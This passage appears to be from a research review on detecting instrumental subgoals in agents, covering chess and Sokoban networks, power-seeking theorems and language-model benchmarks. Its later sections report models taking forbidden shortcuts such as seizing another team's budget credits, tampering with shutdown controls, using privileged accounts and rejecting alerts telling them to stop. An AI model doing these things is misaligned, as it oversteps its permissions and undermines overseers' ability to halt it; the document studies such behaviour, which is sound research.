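The researchers think such positions most likely never came up in training. A network with limited capacity learns what lowers its average loss, and in most games answering threats and keeping pieces helps. The researchers infer that Leela learned this from ordinary positions and applies it to puzzles where it is wrong. The check supports that account, but it rules out the training objective as the cause only for the current Leela. The search used the finished network's value head, and earlier versions with poorer value estimates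 may have produced less accurate training targets for similar sacrifices.

### What search repairs

In normal use, Leela searches before it moves. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the policy head's probability, N(s, a) counts the visits to the move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from the position, and c controls how much the search explores. A low P delays a good move without excluding it. In the f1 puzzle, the queen retreat starts with about four times the exploration bonus of the winning capture, after the engine's usual flattening of the probabilities. Once the search has tried the capture, the value head recognises the win and Q takes over.

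The researchers compared the normal engine with a version whose policy head reads layer 13 instead of the last layer. The table shows the share of puzzles in which each version played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, normal | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
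| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles, because the engine plays the policy head's top choice when it searches only one position. The later rows show that the final layer's mistakes make the engine search somewhat more but rarely make it miss the win.

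### Habit, prior or selection

If the caution were an instrumental subgoal, it should give way once the network has found that a sacrifice wins. In many forgotten puzzles it does not give way, even though the network represents the next move and the quiet alternative loses. The caution therefore fails the third test, as we would expect of a heuristic whose weight depends too little on the position.

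Either the weight is not completely fixed, or other parts of the network often outweigh it. In one solved puzzle that also has a queen sacrifice and a back-rank mate, the last layer raises the probability of the winning move from 22.3% to 58.9%. It also raises the probability of a knight sacrifice that appears to be Jenner and colleagues' main example, from 33.2% to 70.7%. As with the smothered mate, a constant penalty for risk could produce both outcomes if a bonus for a promising attack sometimes outweighed it.

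One defence of Leela is that its policy head was never meant to play alone. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that AlphaZero's choice of moves depends mostly on the value head, and that the policy head provides a starting guess for the search. Replacing the policy head with equal probabilities for all moves weakens the program only somewhat, while replacing the value head with random numbers makes its play almost random. A starting guess that is right in most games but slow to find a few sacrifices is good enough when the search can correct it, and here over 90% of the search's visits go to the right move. The error therefore does little harm, but the caution is still a heuristic.

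A better defence is that Leela's look-ahead in a single pass may sometimes suggest a winning sacrifice where there is none. If so, some distrust of sacrifices is sensible, even for a player who values safety only as a means to winning. This defence is weaker when the value head already rates the position as lost, because a failed sacrifice would then make little difference. But many forgotten puzzles are not rated as lost. On average, the value head gives a draw the highest probability, so a failed sacrifice could often turn a likely draw into a loss.

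The choice of puzzles makes this defence hard to assess. Nearly every puzzle has a sacrifice or another forcing move that works, and the filters keep puzzles where the winning move looks bad to a weak network. Forgotten puzzles are also, by definition, cases where the later layers made things worse. In the tournament the later layers helped overall, as the full network was rated about 600 points above layer 13. The steering results also all come from puzzles, and in ordinary games the same steering could make Leela play worse by leading it to ignore real threats or sacrifice pieces for nothing.

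Selection can explain why the error looks so common, but not why steering against a few related concepts corrects most of the errors. To separate habit from justified doubt, researchers could make a second version of each puzzle, with an added defender that refutes the sacrifice, and measure how much the last layers change the move's odds in both versions. Habit would lower the odds by about the same amount each time, while justified doubt would lower them mainly in positions where Leela's calculations tend to be unreliable.

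The most plausible account so far is that Leela combines some real calculation with a learned preference for safe-looking moves, and that this preference stays too strong when the calculation is right. The account is incomplete because Sandmann and colleagues did not find the circuit that produces the caution. They acknowledge that Stockfish's scores are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents and that they ran the causal tests on a single network. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also solve some puzzles midway through and then lose the solution, but nobody has shown that caution is the reason.

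## Sokoban and maze agents whose plans and targets can be located

Researchers have only partly traced the computations behind Leela's moves. They have traced much more of the computation in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can leave a box stuck and make the level unsolvable.

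A box usually needs several pushes to reach a target, and the squares it crosses are worth reaching only because they lie on the way. If a network represents those squares and uses them to choose its first push, they are good candidates for instrumental subgoals. In the small walled level below, each arrow shows which way to push the box from that square.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
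| **1** | | player | | | |
| **2** | | box ↓ | | wall | |
| **3** | | ↓ | wall | wall | |
| **4** | | → | → | → | target |

The player pushes the box down twice, walks around to A4 and pushes it right three times. Pushing the box right from B2 to C2 would bring it closer to the target but lose the level. At C2, walls block the box to the right and below, and the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it left or up.

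### A network without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a search program or a model of the game's rules. Their network has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one number for each square of the board. It is recurrent, meaning it carries these numbers from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and the researchers call each run a tick.

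After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. On harder levels, making the agent stand still for a few steps at the start improved its results by about 5%. The board did not change during those steps, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation.

The agent earned 10 points for completing a level, gained 1 for each box it put on a target, lost 1 for each box it took off, and lost a small amount for each step. Putting a box on a target was therefore not purely a means to completing the level. Over a whole game, the box rewards add up to the number of boxes on targets at the end minus the number at the start, so the agent can gain from them without solving the level. The potential-based bonus for material avoided this problem by returning to zero when the game ended. The squares on the way to a target carry no reward, so they are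 clearer examples of instrumental subgoals.

### Reading and editing routes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design. For every square, they probed the network for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

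The correct answers for the probes depend on what the agent does later, so the current board alone does not determine them. Each probe has just 160 weights and uses only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square, but it did far better than a probe that used the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan square by square.

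The decoded arrows usually form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions increasingly well. In some hand-built levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then changed over later ticks to lead one of them elsewhere. In one of these levels, the upper box could reach only that target, and the network rerouted the other box.

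To test whether the agent relies on these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them by steering. They took a probe's 32 weights for the answer they wanted and added them to the activations of a square.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

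| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits meet the second test, use, but they are fairly heavy-handed because they suppress one route and point to the only other one in a level designed for the purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on difficult standard levels, changing the stored push on a single square. The agent followed the change in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without an obvious deadlock.

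The agent tended not to follow an edit that would have trapped a box against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, it usually formed and followed a better route. A network that only executed its stored moves would have continued along the edited route.

### A rewarded push that ruins the level

Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious push earns a point but makes the level unsolvable. The agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target lie at the far end of the corridor. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, the box blocks the agent from entering the corridor.

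When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. To do so at a length of 10, it had to stand still for two steps, and at a length of 14, for three. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first has the agent push the box straight onto the target. Meanwhile, a path for the agent grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once this path reaches the entrance, the plan changes, and the agent pushes the first box out of the way.

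The timing and the growing path together are good evidence on the third test. The timing alone does not prove that the network plans, because information takes longer to travel down a longer corridor whatever the network does with it. The agent gives up a push with an immediate reward when that push conflicts with a route it needs. It behaves as if it valued mobility, but it keeps the corridor open because one particular path runs through the entrance, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the agent represents mobility in general.

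In another set of levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the agent's first step. In all five published examples, the network dropped the blocked route and formed another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the old route in two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. Keeping the longer route is a weakness in planning, but it does not count as failing the third test, because that route still leads to the target.

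Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent often walks in a circle before touching any box, even though it loses points for every step. This habit also looks instrumental, because circling evidently gives the network time to plan. The decoded plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. However, a probe for whether the agent was currently in a circle did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Training may have favoured walking around until the plan settles, without the network representing extra time as a goal.

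### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They found that individual channels, which they call *path channels*, store the plan, so probes are unnecessary. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover up to 50. The network can therefore plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down from it.

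A simplified update rule shows how the channels produce a route. Let R(x) and D(x) be the strength of "push right" and "push down" on square x. With only these two directions and one channel for each, the new strength of "push right" is roughly

R′(x) = f(α[R(left) + R(right)] + β[D(above) + D(right)] − γD(x) + e(x))

where "left", "right" and "above" are the squares next to x, and f keeps the result within bounds. The term e(x) comes from the board, and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. The real network spreads this calculation over many channels and layers, but the parts correspond to mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues identified. In the small level above, they would work as follows.

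1. **Starting points.** The board input activates pushes down and right on B2, where the box stands, and a push right on D4, next to the target.
2. **Extension forward from the box.** A push down from B2 would put the box on B3, so "down" spreads to B3. In the same way, "right" spreads from B2 to C2.
3. **Extension backward from the target.** A box that is to be pushed right from D4 must first get there, so "right" spreads from D4 back to C4 and then to B4.
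4. **Turns.** A push down from B3 would put the box on B4, where the forward route can join the backward one by turning right. The weights for turning, β, are smaller than those for continuing straight, α, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something stops it.
5. **Pruning.** The wall at D2 produces a negative value. The same weights that extend routes carry this value back to C2 and then to B2, weakening the push right.
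6. **Competition.** Different directions on the same square suppress each other, which is what the γ term represents. On B2, "down" therefore wins over the weakened "right".

Extending a route from the target is a form of backward chaining, the most direct way to derive subgoals from a goal. The planner starts from the goal and finds what has to be true just before it, then what has to be true before that. C4 enters the plan because a box on C4 can be pushed to D4, and a box on D4 can be pushed to the target.

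Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels and compared them with the other 37. For each group, they erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the others. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not mainly due to group size.

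They also edited the path channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that store box pushes and in 53.2% for those that store the agent's own steps. The latter channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which probably explains the lower figure. Because these edits tested only the next action, they provide less evidence about distant parts of a route than the edits by Bush and colleagues do.

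To test pruning, the researchers looked for moments when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value, then made that value positive. The plan kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones. In one level, the change led the network to plan a route through a wall. Removing the weights through which two directions suppress each other left two rival routes active at once, as expected.

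The researchers also tested the network on a 40-by-40 level, much larger than the 10-by-10 grids used in training. The original network failed because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved the level, without further training, when the researchers multiplied by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the plan. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) There would be little reason to expect this change to help if the network had relied on memorised layouts.

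Four other networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and weights. The explanation does not yet cover how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the route it chooses.

### A maze agent with a movable target

While the Sokoban studies locate routes, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) locates a target. It studies a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

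About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels have high activations at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. At the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases if the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

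The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 activations. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped a little, but moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

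These results show that the network represents a target and uses it to choose moves. Reaching the cheese was the whole task in training, so the results are not evidence of a subgoal. A subgoal would be something like a junction that the agent heads for because the path to the cheese runs through it. The experiments move the end point but do not establish how the network finds its way there.

The corner is a better example of a heuristic. Going there was useful in training because the cheese was always nearby, but the agent still goes there in mazes where this does not help. Its pursuit of the cheese also depends on the straight-line distance to it, even after accounting for the number of steps, though this distance matters little in a maze if the number of steps is the same. Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, which fits its behaviour well.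 But depending on context is not enough to pass the third test, because the context that affects the network may be unrelated to whether the corner or the cheese is worth pursuing.

### Stored routes as subgoals or as moves

A path channel in the Sokoban network contains more than a list of moves such as "down, down, right, right, right", which doesn't specify any squares, because the network ties each push to the state in which it applies. A sceptic could still object that a path channel is only an instruction for moving, such as "if a box is here, push it right". A signpost gives the same kind of instruction without making its own location worth visiting.

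How the squares enter the plan is more important. The network finds some by working back from a target, and these are in the plan because they lead to the target, which is close to the definition of an instrumental subgoal. Squares it finds by working forward from a box fit that definition less well, since the network starts this process before it has established that the route leads anywhere. Bush and colleagues found that the network forms routes even in levels with no agent, where nobody can push anything. In some of these levels it later lost the route, for unknown reasons. Such levels never occurred in training, so this may be weak evidence about normal play, but it suggests that boxes and targets trigger the process automatically.

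The squares on a route pass the first two tests, because probes and path channels reveal them and editing them changes what the agent does. The evidence for the fourth test is also better than any from chess networks, because researchers can follow the chain from a target back to the present push. The evidence for the third test is supportive but comes mostly from levels built by hand. The network drops routes that a wall blocks, reroutes one of two boxes heading for the same target, and gives up a rewarded push that would close a corridor. It does not always make such corrections. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that in one level the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

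It is less clear whether the network assigns a value to these states. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. By 2025, they saw the strength of the path channels as something like a value function, because it rises near targets, falls near obstacles and determines which route the network chooses. They now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning.

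One of their own experiments shows how unusual this value function would be. They started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, although every extra step loses points. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first. It therefore has no explicit estimate of the points a route will lose. The squares can still count as subgoals, since the definition requires the agent to pursue a state because it leads to the goal, but doesn't require it to compare every way of getting there.

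A more serious gap is that researchers can change the Sokoban agent's route but can't yet select a target inside the network and observe it compute a new route. The 2024 study also trained a probe to find which target the agent would fill next. The probe's F1 score was 54.3%, and editing the network with it had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases. Researchers can change the maze agent's target, but they don't know how its network finds the route.

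Moving a Sokoban target after the network has formed a route would help to close this gap. If the new target requires pushing the box the other way at some point, squares that lie only on the old route should lose their activation, starting from the old target, while squares on both routes should keep it. If the old route stayed active as far as the target's former square, it would look more like a stored sequence of moves.

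### Why the same evidence is harder to get in chess

Recurrence makes the Sokoban network easier to study, since researchers can watch a plan develop from tick to tick and give it more time, but a network does not seem to need recurrence to form a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a Sokoban network that carries nothing over between moves, and could read its future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network builds its plan afresh at every move, mostly in its early and middle layers. Leela must also do all its work in a single pass, so it is more comparable to this network than to the recurrent one.

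A bigger difference is that Sokoban has only one player. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a single route to each target is enough. A chess plan has to survive the opponent's best reply, and a square that is useful after one reply may be useless after another, so an arrow on each square could not represent the plan. Routes are also easier to extend in Sokoban, because a box moves one square at a time and the network's weights connect neighbouring squares, whereas a chess queen can cross the board in one move.

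Sokoban marks its targets on the board, which Bush and colleagues point out makes the game unusually well suited to searching from both ends. In chess, checkmate can occur in an enormous number of positions, and nothing on the board marks the one to aim for. A chess network could still work backwards from a familiar mating pattern, but the look-ahead experiments on Leela do not show whether it does.

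## Detecting instrumental reasoning in general agents

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), one of the first arguments that general agents would develop instrumental subgoals, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, since all of these would help it win more games. AlphaZero has roughly the same goal but no way to do any of these things, and its inputs and outputs don't even let it represent being switched off.

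Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are self-preservation, acquiring resources (which resembles material in chess) and keeping options open (which resembles mobility).

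### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent adds up the rewards of the states it visits, with a discount factor γ. Let V*(s, R) be the most that the agent can collect starting from state s. The power of s is then an average over many reward functions:

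POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead-end state, such as being switched off, the agent receives the same reward forever, so the formula reduces to that reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With nine such states to choose from, the average is 9/10. More options give the agent more power, even though none of the reward functions being averaged rewards having options.

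The main argument for keeping options open works by swapping rewards. In a simple example, an agent must enter one of two rooms and can never leave. The right-hand room has a matching state for every state in the left-hand room, plus an extra one. If a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the right-hand room better. The reverse is not always true, because the best state may be the extra one. Turner and colleagues therefore say that "most" reward functions favour the right-hand room, meaning most of the ways to reassign a given set of rewards to the states.

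A related theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while an agent that stays alive can reach thousands of possible end states. Most reward functions over those states favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents that people can switch off.

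The theorems concern optimal behaviour in fully observable environments. The researchers only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also construct an environment in which moving to a more powerful state is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### One goal and many positions

The comparison with chess fails in one important respect, because power is an average over goals and depends on which goals are included. With only one goal, power is how well the agent can do at that goal. Turner and colleagues note that even the dead end has the greatest possible power if the agent gets its reward only there. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, the power of a chess position for AlphaZero is the result it can achieve from there. In the zugzwang position, having five losing king moves therefore adds no power. The value head already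 estimates the achievable result, so mobility has no separate role.

A closer chess equivalent of the theorem would use many goals on the same board, such as giving mate, being stalemated, getting the king to the far side or losing every piece. Having more available moves would probably help with most of these. More material would help with some, but it would hinder a player trying to lose every piece.

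Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of both goals and situations. A chess network has one goal but faces many situations, so chess tests only the claim about situations. The network may cache a rook's average worth across many of them. Turner and colleagues instead average over goals. An outside observer calculates that average, and an agent with one known goal has no use for it. If the agent is optimal, it gives up the rook whenever the rook doesn't help. Turner and colleagues' theorems also don't distinguish an agent that works out the right action from one that has stored it for every state.

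### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis moves too quickly from the claim that a subgoal is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Fears of catastrophe require a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The inference from usefulness to pursuit is unusually easy to justify for a chess network, because the network has no competing goals and would fail to pursue a useful subgoal only if it did not detect that the subgoal was useful.

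One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which is far from showing that agents would seek to disempower humanity. An agent whose only goal is to save whales would want power in Turner and colleagues' sense.

Another objection involves replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would realise that all these states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

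Thorstad's third objection is to swapping rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that does not mean this person could easily have become one. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about an agent whose training shaped its values.

The fullest reply, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to a similar critique by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and the probabilities it could give them. If one position offers everything that another does and more, no agent that maximises expected utility does better in the second. Under a slightly stronger condition, every such agent that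 cares about the outcomes at all strictly prefers the first and would take some risk to reach it. This result applies to staying alive and acquiring free information.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. The proof compares two kinds of control over three possible outcomes. The table shows the expected utility of each kind when a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

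| The agent's view of the outcomes | Rule out one outcome, with equal chances of the other two | Raise one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Two good, one bad | 1 | 0.8 |
| One good, two bad | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first kind of control, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim is partly true but may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving an incentive from assumptions about persistence, without averaging over goals. But it concedes that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size.

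These replies leave much of Thorstad's third objection unanswered, since we still need to know something about an agent's goals. On Dreamland, the zugzwang example favours the view that counting options is not enough, since options matter only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. Turner and colleagues point out that designers who try to write a good reward function may find it hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a particular trained agent has acquired power-seeking as a subgoal.

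### How often language models take instrumental shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) has the design closest to the third test, of whether a concept's weight depends on its usefulness. The researchers gave ten language models seven office tasks on a simulated computer. In one, the model has to keep a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. It can scale services down and request an extension or, as a shortcut, take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include tampering with shutdown controls and using an account with higher privileges. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, with three attempts per model at each version, for 1,680 attempts in total.

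Models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate.

| Version of the task | Attempts that used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 1.9% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route fails | 17.6% |
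| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it does not help | 0.5% |

The last two rows resemble the mouse experiment in which a free drink removed the reason to press the lever. The shortcut was still available and allowed, but the models almost stopped using it once it served no purpose. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. The models' behaviour depended on whether the shortcut was useful, but a learned rule such as "if the official tool fails, try another one that might work" could produce much of the same pattern. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded the models' behaviour, not their underlying goals, and they found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

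Other benchmarks count behaviour that the task does not require. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row per run and 2,800 tasks in total. Another language model judged whether the models acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. It flagged 51 tasks (1.82%), of which human reviewers upheld 40. The corrected rate was 1.43% overall and ranged from 0% to 5.56% across models. These rates assume that the judge missed no cases. The reviewers found none among the unflagged tasks, but they checked only a sample.

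In half the runs, the researchers warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If the models had a subgoal of self-preservation, we might expect the warning to increase the flagged behaviour. The rate was 2.00% without the warning and 1.00% with it, although these were only 14 and 7 tasks. When the researchers said they would look for shortcuts, the rate was 2.14% with or without the warning.

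Some behaviour that looks like self-preservation has another plausible explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the security alerts that told it to abandon its work. It argued that they were manipulation attempts because they arrived as user messages rather than system messages. Azarm and colleagues counted these rejections separately from power-seeking. They also suspect that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flagged actions, such as starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet, came from hallucination.

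The definition also makes detection harder because a model that takes a resource that does not help with its task may be acting out of habit instead of pursuing an instrumental subgoal. *SysAdmin* detects both, but it would miss a model that pursues power only when the task requires it. *Instrumental Choices* can better separate out the effect of usefulness because it varies how useful an action is while keeping the action available.

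A third approach asks models to describe what they would do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 written scenarios about topics such as evading shutdown and self-replication. RLVR is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Like AlphaZero's training, it rewards results without rewarding the model for gaining resources or surviving.

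| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Training on results therefore did not steadily increase such responses. In a larger model of the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last. The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two judge models agreed on 69% of responses on average, but only 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked.

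Alparslan and colleagues emphasise that a positive score does not establish an internal goal, and that settling the question requires looking inside the model. The decline in scores may be just as superficial, since later training could have made the model less likely to express instrumental reasoning without removing the underlying representations. Lower scores also would not rule out that the model had learned to appear aligned.

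The wording of the prompt can change the results even more than training does. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same scenarios but added a short text that either encouraged or forbade instrumental behaviour. The rate of such behaviour for Qwen3-30B Instruct was 81.7% with the encouraging text and 2.8% with the forbidding one. Answers that a few sentences can reverse are weak evidence that a model has a firm goal of self-preservation. But the low rate does not prove that the model lacks one, since several internal explanations fit the same outputs.

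*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) warns that research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The apes' combinations of signs impressed researchers until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Terrace also considered a simpler explanation, that Nim kept signing until he got food. For language models, Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions and clearly stated alternative explanations. Heuristics are one such alternative, which game researchers have had to consider from the start.

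### Maps and plans inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a test of usefulness with probes. The language model GPT-OSS-20B saw the whole of a small grid as text and had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key.

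The model collected the key in all 100 runs when it needed it, but in only 17% of runs when it did not. This makes getting the key a good candidate for an instrumental subgoal. But in the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong steps led towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took the path with the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference should take it about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it combines a subgoal with a habit, as Leela seems to combine calculation with caution. Thorstad mentions a simpler example, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

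To see what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations in grids without keys or doors. Using activations from just before the model began to reason in writing, a small neural network identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear probe did much worse. On 11-by-11 grids, the neural network identified 75.7% of squares and the linear probe 39.1%. Even on the largest grids, the estimate of the goal's position was off by fewer than two steps on average.

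These maps help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. A model that misreads the grid may therefore still be pursuing the goal. The same difficulty arises in game studies when KataGo fails to defend a group it has wrongly judged safe.

The researchers also used probes to predict the model's next ten steps at once from its activations. The best probe predicted the first step correctly in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the written reasoning, and in 66.5% using activations from after it. The earlier activations were more informative about the first five steps together, but the probe got all five right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore encodes some information about its later steps, though much less clearly than the Sokoban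 network encodes its routes.

Arghal and colleagues have little evidence that the model uses the information their probes decode. In their preliminary patching experiments, changing the activations at the probed positions in one layer had no effect on the model's actions. Patching changed the actions only when it was applied to all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the action. The map therefore passes the first test, but the second remains open. The probes also had no category for keys, so the experiment does not show how the model represents its clearest subgoal, the key. Comparing the same grid with and without the door would show whether the key's representation weakens when the key has no use.

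Anthropic researchers had found stronger causal evidence of planning in 2025, in a much smaller task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line with a different ending. The experiment shows that a language model can choose its present words as steps towards a later one, much as a chess player chooses the first move of a combination to prepare for the third. It did not test whether models pursue subgoals such as acquiring resources.

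### What a detector would need

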